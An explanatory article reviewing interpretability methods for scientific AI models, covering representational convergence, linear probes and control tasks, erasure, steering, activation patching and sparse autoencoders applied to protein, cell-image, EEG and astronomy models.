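In a larger experiment, the researchers trained the model on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the second mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

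The training task did not require Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and the researchers calculated its positions with an equation that goes back to Kepler. The model could have predicted the orbits from their geometry alone. The researchers also tested pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the resulting formula was no closer to Newton's.

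Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on written records of games of the board game Othello, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. They then trained one of the networks further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network seems to have tracked just enough to predict the next move, which was all its original training rewarded.

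These experiments are limited because further training changes a model's weights. The original planet model may have contained some trace of Newton's law that the new training failed to use. Even if it did, its accurate predictions of orbits did not show whether the law was there in a usable form. The researchers could tell only when they tested the model on a different kind of task.

The design of a network can make a familiar law more likely to emerge. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier project that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network whose designers had built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed to find the law and how such built-in preferences guide what a model learns.

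### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network for every position produces the whole picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour.

One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors could breed pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more favourites, and a program altered the networks behind those to produce the next set. The researchers then took the same arrangement of layers, started from random weights and trained the new network in the usual way to copy the skull, and the two skulls look the same.

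The two networks produce the same output but have different internal workings. The researchers drew each unit's activations as a picture, with one value for each position. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of these pictures match from an early stage, and certain units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The conventionally trained network contains many more, mostly irregular patches, and the two sides do not match until the final output.

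The researchers also used interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's weights or activations. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the conventionally trained network, changing any one weight distorted the picture without producing a meaningful change like these.

The second network might contain the same orderly parts, but with each spread over many units, so that drawing one unit at a time would hide them. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking at combinations of units and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The second network still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations of the skull.

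This is good evidence that complete knowledge of behaviour can be insufficient to determine the mechanism. It is weaker evidence about how much ordinary models differ from one another, because the researchers analysed only three pictures in depth and Picbreeder's method of breeding networks is unlike normal training.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models contain similar disorder, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3, an older language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. They take this as a sign that it used different computations for the two questions. The errors fit that explanation, but they are behaviour, so they don't directly show which computations the model used.

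### Do good models become alike?

A task may have many possible mechanisms, but training might lead good models to only a few of them. If so, a model's good performance would reveal a lot about its inner workings. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a reason to expect this. According to the hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, because they all learn about the same world. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

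To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs, or matching ones such as a picture and its caption, and compare how each model arranges them. They cannot simply compare the models' activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of units and use them in different ways.

One measure looks at nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the inputs with the most similar activations in each model and calculates how much the two lists overlap. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the whole arrangement into account:

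CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. If each model has only one activation per input, CKA equals the square of their ordinary correlation.

In this invented example, each model has one activation, and the table lists its value for six proteins.

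| Protein | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every protein has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 100%. But only one of the models places A and B closer to E and F than C and D are, and CKA is only 0.25. Whether two models count as similar therefore depends on the measure.

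### Evidence from models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take text codes for molecules as input, while others take atomic coordinates or the amino acid sequences of proteins. The researchers recorded the activations of each model's last hidden layer and compared them using several measures.

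Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. Models that used text codes also agreed somewhat with models that used atomic coordinates, even though the codes do not specify a molecule's three-dimensional shape. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed almost twice as strongly as the best of these small-molecule pairs, which fits the evidence that sequence models acquire information about folds.

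Models can represent something similarly but poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues also gave models trained mainly on materials a set of molecules very different from their training data. Nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. These representations were more alike than before on measures of their overall arrangement, because the models all left out much the same detail.

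The study did not include models trained on pictures of cells. The evidence for these models is less encouraging, because Gupta and colleagues found no correlation between SubCell's similarities and ESM2's.

### Similarity that does not come from learning

Unrelated representations can also look similar by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why this is more likely in large models. The first is width, the number of activations in a layer. When width is large compared with the number of test inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated data. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. With 1,024 inputs and lists of 10 neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

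The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances to find a good match. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if their representations were not converging.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one input are paired with the other model's activations for a different input. They repeat the comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and find the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. That score becomes zero on the corrected scale. If it is 0.5 and the score without shuffling is 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

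They applied the method to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed close to 0.85. The researchers conclude that better models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall arrangements of inputs match. They call this the Aristotelian view.

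The correction probably weakens the results less for models of matter. Edamadaka and colleagues mainly used a measure that gives weight to nearest neighbours, and they compared only the last hidden layer of each model, so they did not search for the best match.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose an explanation for why models agree about neighbours. In their account, a representation is approximately a sum of the input's attributes. Two proteins that share many attributes, such as being abundant and sitting in the nucleus, would be close together in any good model, but their exact distance would depend on the weight each model gives each attribute. They also found that language models agreed more about common words than rare ones, which suggests that a lack of training data makes representations less alike.

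Shuffling removes similarity that arises by chance, but not similarity that comes from the design of the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined this by comparing 14 language models with untrained versions on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness.

| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
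| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |

The untrained models were more alike on both measures, so training made these models less similar. Width may have inflated the CKA scores, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in nearest-neighbour overlap. The models have broadly similar designs and received the same problems, which may be enough to produce similar representations without any learning.

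This result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Those models receive very different inputs, so untrained versions would probably have much less in common. Comparing them with untrained networks would still be useful, because two models can match more closely than a randomly shuffled baseline even when training did not cause the match.

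Usama and Chang also found that the models were more similar, on average, on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work in similar ways, whereas other subjects allow more variety. They did not test this explanation separately.

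### What convergence would settle

If good models converge, even if only on nearest neighbours, then training narrows the range of possible representations. Researchers who found that one good model groups certain proteins together could reasonably expect another to do the same. They would still have to examine the second model's activations to be sure, because good behaviour alone would not show that it groups the proteins that way.

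Convergence would not show what the shared representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs but also to a horse in poor light, its responses alone do not establish whether it represents dogs or something broader. Similarly, two cell-image models might both have an activation that is high for proteins in a membrane and for proteins with a membrane-spanning helix, because the two properties usually occur together. Even a perfect match between the models would not show whether the activation represents the location or the helix. Landau and Keren argue that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the model uses it.

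Similar representations can also lead to different computations. Usama and Chang divided each language model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Before this point, the models represented the problems in similar ways, with an average CKA of 0.875 between models. After it, as the models produced their answers, the average was only 0.274. The clock and pizza methods also start with the same circle of numbers, but the clock method adds the angles while the pizza method finds the halfway point.

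## Representation: information can be present without being used

Researchers who write that a cell-image model represents a protein's location, or that its activations encode the location, may be making any of three claims:

1. A separate program can work out the location from the activations.
2. Training led the model to compute the location because doing so helped with its task.
3. The model's output depends on the location information.

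Some of these claims can be true while others are false. An untrained network's activations contain information about how bright a picture is, and its output changes with the brightness, even though no training has shaped it to compute brightness. A trained model may use a property in an early layer, and traces of that property may remain in later layers that don't use it.

A probe tests only whether the activations contain the information. To find out whether the output depends on it, researchers have to change the activations. The claim about purpose also needs evidence about training, such as a comparison with an untrained baseline.

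### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers freeze the model, give it inputs for which they already know the property, and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = g(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The function g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total into a probability.

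Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe for membrane-spanning helices has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −4. For a protein with activations (3, 1), the total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 4 = 1, which gives a 73% probability of a helix. For a protein with activations (2, 3), the total is −3 and the probability is 5%. Moving the activations in the direction defined by the weights raises the probability, while moving them at right angles to it has no effect.

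A low score does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to read it, as Barez and colleagues point out. A probe with layers of its own can read more complicated patterns, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising the words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its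 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One extra layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One extra layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units could have got most of its score by memorising.

The control score also depends on how easily a probe can recognise individual words from the activations, so it does not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for a similar reason. Its new type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

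Memorising is less of a problem when the test uses new proteins, because a probe cannot have memorised random labels for proteins outside its training data. The greater risk is that the probe detects a property correlated with the one being tested. Isselmann and colleagues found that their best cell-image model grouped proteins with a single known location into clear clusters by location. A probe for helices could identify a protein's cluster and use that to predict whether the protein has helices.

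*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that suits this problem. Its probes predicted whether activations copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept the labels' link with position but broke any link with other information in the activations. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

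The same control would change the result of the invented helix example, in which a probe classified 90% of 1,000 proteins correctly. If the researchers shuffle the labels among all the proteins, the best a probe can do on new proteins is to always answer "no", which is right 70% of the time, so the selectivity is 20 points. If they shuffle the labels separately within the membrane proteins and within the others, a probe can still be right 88% of the time from location alone, and the selectivity falls to 2 points.

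### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the activations should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. For one probe direction w, the erased activations are

h′ = h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w

In the example with w = (2, −1), this changes (3, 1) to (1, 2) and (2, 3) to (1.6, 3.2). Now w · h′ is zero for both proteins, so the probe's output is the same for each. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the process until a linear probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

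Removing any information can damage a model, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. In another control, they supplied the correct labels after the erasure and retrained the model's final step. If performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

They applied the test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Erasing information about broad word classes, such as noun and verb, from its last layer reduced its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could also detect where phrases began, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But when the researchers erased this information, BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, the same erasure lowered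 accuracy by less than one point. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its final step hardly depends on them.

Erasure can easily remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment. To erase words' grammatical roles, the original method removed 779 directions, which reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. Removing as many random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so the original drop was not evidence that BERT used grammatical roles. A more precise method, based on the average activations for each role, removed only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% when random directions were removed. BERT does seem to use grammatical roles, but erasing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points, not 85.

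A drop that clearly exceeds the random control shows that the output depends on something along the erased directions, though this could be a correlated property. If there is no drop, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the information at that layer, but the model may have another copy of it or encode it in a form that linear erasure does not remove.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applied probing and erasure to models of EEG, the electrical activity that sensors on the scalp record from the brain. The researchers tested 63 measurements that clinicians and scientists had designed by hand, such as signal strength at certain frequencies. They tested each one in three models on five tasks, including detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages, which gave 945 combinations. Probes could read the measurement in 847 of these. Erasing it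 reduced performance more than the random control did in 648, or about three quarters of the readable cases. In the other 199, the information was present but the researchers found no evidence that the model used it. They erased each measurement at only one layer and used a simplified form of erasure, so the test may have missed use in some of the 199.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a direction v to the activations and measures how the output changes:

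h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations for inputs that have the property and subtracting the average for inputs that lack it.

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) steered ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, which predict protein structure. Some amino acids are positively charged and others negatively charged, and the attraction between opposite charges can help stabilise a hairpin, a shape in which the protein string turns back so that two stretches lie side by side. The researchers found a charge direction by subtracting the average activations for negative amino acids from those for positive ones.

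They then chose proteins with two neighbouring helices. They added the charge direction to the activations for one helix and subtracted it from those for the other, without changing the amino acid sequence. All three models predicted hairpins in place of some helices, mainly when the researchers steered early layers. Steering both sides of an existing hairpin toward the same charge moved them about a nanometre further apart in the predicted structure. The distance changed smoothly with the strength of the steering, and random directions of the same size had weaker effects.

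A successful steering experiment shows that the direction can control the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding from this alone that the model represents the concept, because the added direction might change the output in some other way. The evidence from Lu and colleagues is stronger than most, because reversing the charges had the opposite effect, as expected from physics. When steering fails, the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, strength or direction.

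*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that steering and erasure are complementary. Erasure tests whether the model needs the information, and steering tests whether changing it has a predictable effect. Neither shows how many directions the computation involves. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), erasing a single direction can succeed even if the model's mechanism uses eight.

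Training rewarded the folding models for using charge to predict a fold, so the same result would be much more surprising in a cell-image model.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a language model that completes sentences about where landmarks are. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall the location.

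Lu and colleagues did this with ESMFold, a model that predicts protein shapes. They copied its activations for a hairpin in one protein into the matching part of another protein, where the model normally predicted a helix, and did the reverse for other pairs. When they replaced the activations throughout the main part of the model, the predicted shape changed in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

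They then used the successful pairs to find where the network determines the shape. These models have one set of activations for each amino acid and another for each pair of amino acids. In ESMFold and OpenFold, copying the activations for single amino acids worked in early layers, while copying those for pairs worked in later ones. In another test, copying pair activations brought distant parts of a protein into contact in 46% to 73% of cases, compared with 6% to 9% for random changes of the same size.

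The advantage over random changes is sometimes smaller. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports that switching off selected pair features in ESMFold changed the predicted distances 1.81 times as much as a matched control did, so the control produced more than half as much change.

If patching changes the answer in the expected way, the copied activations contain enough information to produce that change in the second run, but this does not show that the second run would normally use the same component. If the answer stays the same, other components may still be supplying the original information, so the 60% of attempts that failed in ESMFold are weak evidence that the copied activations were irrelevant.

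### When several copies hide a dependence

A model can depend on a property even when removing the component that best encodes it does not harm the model's performance. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found an example in AION-1, a model trained on images and other measurements of the sky. They used it to predict a galaxy's redshift, or how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light. Its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in redshift with brightness measurements alone, and 93% with images added.

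Most of the improvement from images arose in the first layer, which has 12 attention heads. These heads work in parallel and combine information from different places in the input. The researchers used probes to find the head that best encoded how spread out a galaxy was. Removing this head barely affected the predictions.

The model nevertheless relied on the galaxy's size. When the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the predictions accounted for only 56% of the variation, and they worsened most for the most spread-out galaxies. Several heads carried the size information, so when one was missing, the others could make up for it. Even after the researchers erased this information from the first layer's output, a probe could read it again one layer later.

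Another head showed the reverse pattern. Probes found only weak information in it about the dust that dims a galaxy's light, but removing the head eliminated most of the benefit of images, especially for the dustiest galaxies. None of the astronomical calculations the researchers tested explained what it does. A researcher who used probe scores to choose which parts of the model to study would have overlooked it.

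Redundancy also complicates a result about scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that their attention patterns contain information about which genes regulate others, but that removing the heads associated with regulation did no measurable damage. The models may not use this information, or they may have copies of it elsewhere. Kendiukhov's other tests make it more plausible that the models don't use it, since simple facts about individual genes predicted what happens when a gene's activity changes better than the attention patterns did.

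These models do use some biological information. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes switching off 50 Geneformer features associated with known groups of genes. The most specific feature affected the outputs for its own group 114.5 times as strongly as those for other genes. The effects were much weaker in scGPT, but that test replaced every gene's measured activity with the same value, which probably made it less sensitive.

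### A pathway the model does not normally use

Interventions can also make a model appear to use a direction that it normally ignores. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and only h₃ carries the input to the output. The activation h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

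Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave everything else as it was. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

h′ = h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B)) v

Let the input be 5 in run A and 1 in run B, and let v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Replacing run B's component along v with run A's changes the activations in run B from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁ between the runs causes the patch to activate h₂, which is never active in normal use. The result wrongly suggests that v carries the input to the output.

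The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each test sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, then mentions John again and breaks off as he is giving something to someone. To complete it correctly with "Mary", the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. An automatic search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry this information, because patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. But patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

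Another direction, in the activations carried from layer to layer, passed the check. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now tended to prefer the wrong name, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same correction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the small network, where a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. In GPT-2, the same change would mean mixing activations from different components, so the objection is weaker there. However common the problem is, a direction that has more effect than the whole layer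 containing it needs further checking.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how an intervention can push activations outside their natural range and switch on pathways that are normally inactive. Both patching and strong steering can do this, so researchers need to compare the altered activations with those that real inputs produce.

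### Testing a cell-image model for helices

No published study appears to have run these tests on a cell-image model. Researchers could test whether such a model uses information about membrane-spanning helices when it fills in the hidden parts of a picture. They would erase a direction in the model's activations that represents the helices, then measure how much its prediction error changes.

| Change to the activations | Prediction error |
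|---|---|
| None | 0.040 |
| Erase a random direction | 0.041 |
| Erase a helix direction found using all proteins | 0.052 |

The model uses something along the helix direction, but it may only be the information that the protein is at a membrane. The researchers should therefore find a new direction using proteins from one membrane, half with a helix and half held there by a fatty anchor, with the two groups matched for abundance. If erasing this direction gives an error of 0.041, there is no sign that the model uses anything beyond location and abundance. An error of 0.047 would suggest that it does.

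They could then patch the new direction from a protein with a helix into one with a fatty anchor. Many proteins with a helix reach the cell's outer membrane through the endoplasmic reticulum, where they may leave a faint signal. If the patch makes the model add this signal to its predicted picture, the model's output depends on the direction. However, the direction might represent the protein's route through the cell rather than the helix.

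Mitochondria, the structures that supply much of a cell's energy, could help distinguish these explanations. Most of their proteins, even those with a helix, do not travel through the endoplasmic reticulum. If the direction represents the route, patching it into a mitochondrial protein should wrongly add a signal in the endoplasmic reticulum. If it represents the helix, the patch should instead reproduce whatever difference real pictures show between mitochondrial proteins with and without a helix. If patching produced correct but different changes at the two membranes, and these changes were larger than those from random directions and within the natural range of activations, that would be strong evidence that the model uses structural information.

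The test can work only if matched proteins with and without a helix look different in real pictures. If they look the same, using information about the helix would not have helped the model during training.

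## Features: splitting a representation into parts people can name

A probe can find only the properties that its user thought to test. If a cell-image model had learned to recognise a pattern that no biologist has described, nobody would have the labels needed to train a probe for it. Researchers therefore split the activations into parts without using labels, and then try to find out what each part stands for. They call these parts features. A feature is usually a direction among the activations, and it should stand for one property.

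### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual units that each produce one activation, are the obvious parts to start with, but most respond to several unrelated things or to nothing that people recognise. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared the neurons of a small version of ESM2 with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins. In a layer of 320 neurons, at most 46 clearly matched an annotation.

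A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons. A layer with 320 activations has room for only 320 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these extra directions for separate features as long as few features occur together.

In this invented example, a layer with two activations stores three locations of a protein. The three directions are 120° apart.

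| Location | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 1 | 0 |
| Mitochondria | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Outer membrane | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first activation changes with all three locations and the second with two, so neither neuron has a single meaning. You can still read a location from the activations by multiplying each one by the corresponding number in that location's row, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. For a protein in the mitochondria, this gives 1 for mitochondria and 0 for the other two locations. Features that occur together interfere with each other. If a protein is in both the nucleus and the mitochondria, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of those two locations scores 0.5 instead of 1.

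Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for every feature. They add that the method described next can find readable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not prove the hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model, researchers know neither the directions nor how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns them. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activations:

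z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations, z is the list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

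Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the example, λ is 0.1, and the activations are (2, 0). A strength of 2 for the nucleus alone rebuilds them exactly. Strengths of 3 for the nucleus and 1 for each of the other two also work, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The penalty is 0.2 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

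The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. Lowering the nucleus strength from 2 to 1.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.195, so the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1975. A common variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers fix the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

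None of this requires labels. After training, researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

### Taking a cell-image model apart

In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this method on MAE-L and MAE-G, two large cell-image models from Recursion, where several of the researchers worked. The models had learned by filling in hidden patches of images. The pictures showed cells with six stains, and in many of them a gene had been changed. For each picture, the researchers averaged the activations over all 1,024 patches. In the larger model, this gave 1,664 numbers per picture, which they split into 8,192 possible features with at most 100 active at once.

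Healthy cells differ a lot from one another, for example because they are at different stages of division, and most features would have described these differences. To prevent this, the researchers first measured how much the activations varied among untreated cells, then rescaled them so that they varied equally in every direction. If untreated cells typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a change of 2 becomes 0.2 in the first direction but stays at 2 in the second, where it is unusual.

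They also replaced the encoder with a search. It picks the five feature directions that best match the activations, calculates the strengths that most accurately rebuild the activations, and subtracts the result from them. It repeats this on what is left, for 20 rounds in total. Removing the strongest features early makes weaker ones easier to find later. Training adjusts only the directions. With the rescaled activations, a TopK autoencoder left 8,026 of its 8,192 features almost permanently inactive, compared with 341 for the search.

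Some of the resulting features corresponded to light leaking into the picture or to dead cells. Others responded to long, spindle-shaped cells, tightly packed cells, or changes in a particular part of the cell. One direction linked to the gene OPA-1, which helps maintain the shape of mitochondria, matched areas with enlarged mitochondria. More than 100 features were active at least 10 percentage points more often for one of 39 groups of related genes than for the others. But many of the most selective features tracked the batch, meaning the experiment a picture came from. These features reflect real differences in laboratory conditions rather than in the biology of the cells.

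One feature that the researchers examined in more detail was linked to genes for adherens junctions, which hold neighbouring cells together. Switching off such a gene makes cells small, round and isolated, but some cells escape the change. In five pictures containing 124 cells, an expert judged that 31 had escaped. A map of where each picture matched the feature was dark over 27 of those 31, although nobody had labelled individual cells during training. The five pictures were among those that matched the feature most strongly, so this result may be better than average.

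To measure how much information the features lost, Donhauser and colleagues trained probes on the original activations and on the versions rebuilt from features.

| Property | Possible answers | Accuracy with original activations | Effect of using rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | Almost no loss |
| Batch | 272 | 87.8% | Almost no loss |
| Gene switched off, strong effect | 5 | 94.6% | Almost no loss |
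| Gene partly silenced | 1,138 | 51.6% | Clear loss |
| Group of related genes | 39 | 32.1% | Clear loss |

The features preserved obvious differences and lost some of the subtle ones. The researchers could not tell whether the loss was caused by their method, the size of the models, or subtle changes that the models do not store as directions. The method would probably also miss any faint trace of a protein's fold. None of the features the researchers describe concerns molecular structure.

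It is also unclear how the model uses the features. Only 512 directions in the encoder's activations carry information to the part of the model that draws the hidden patches. Probes for the biological properties worked just as well on the rest of the activations but worse on those 512 directions. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the model uses these properties in its internal processing, but their evidence is indirect because they did not change the features to see whether the predicted picture changed.

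### Features in protein and gene-activity models

Protein models are easier to check because databases describe many proteins amino acid by amino acid. Simon and Zou trained autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer of ESM2. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot annotation, and together they covered 143 kinds of annotation, while the neurons covered 15. Some increase was likely because there were 32 times as many features as neurons, but the number of matches rose 55-fold.

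The numbers overstate how closely the features match the annotations. One feature responds to two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It finds only 1.1% of the amino acids in these regions, but at least one in every region. Simon and Zou measured coverage by region rather than by amino acid, so the feature got a perfect score. This is a sensible way to compare narrow features with broad annotations, but the feature represents the two positions, not the whole region.

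Some features became active for amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, even when they are far apart in the sequence. ESM2 had learned only from sequences, so this adds to the evidence that it acquired information about structure. Steering gave some evidence that the model uses its features, because strengthening a feature for a repeating pattern at one position made the model more likely to predict the same amino acid three positions later.

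Similar features also appear in different protein models. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* reports that 78% of features matched between a larger ESM2 and ESM3, a later model that also handles structures, compared with 14.2% expected by chance.

Biohub released features for ESMC in 2026. *A world model of protein biology* reports that the main autoencoder splits the activations of one layer into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each position. AI agents wrote a description of each feature by comparing it with known biology in protein databases. The ESM Atlas uses the features to organise 6.8 billion proteins, and Biohub reports that the atlas reveals evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes that existing databases had missed. Features can therefore help find related proteins even if some of their descriptions are wrong. The descriptions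 are probably least reliable for features that match nothing in the databases.

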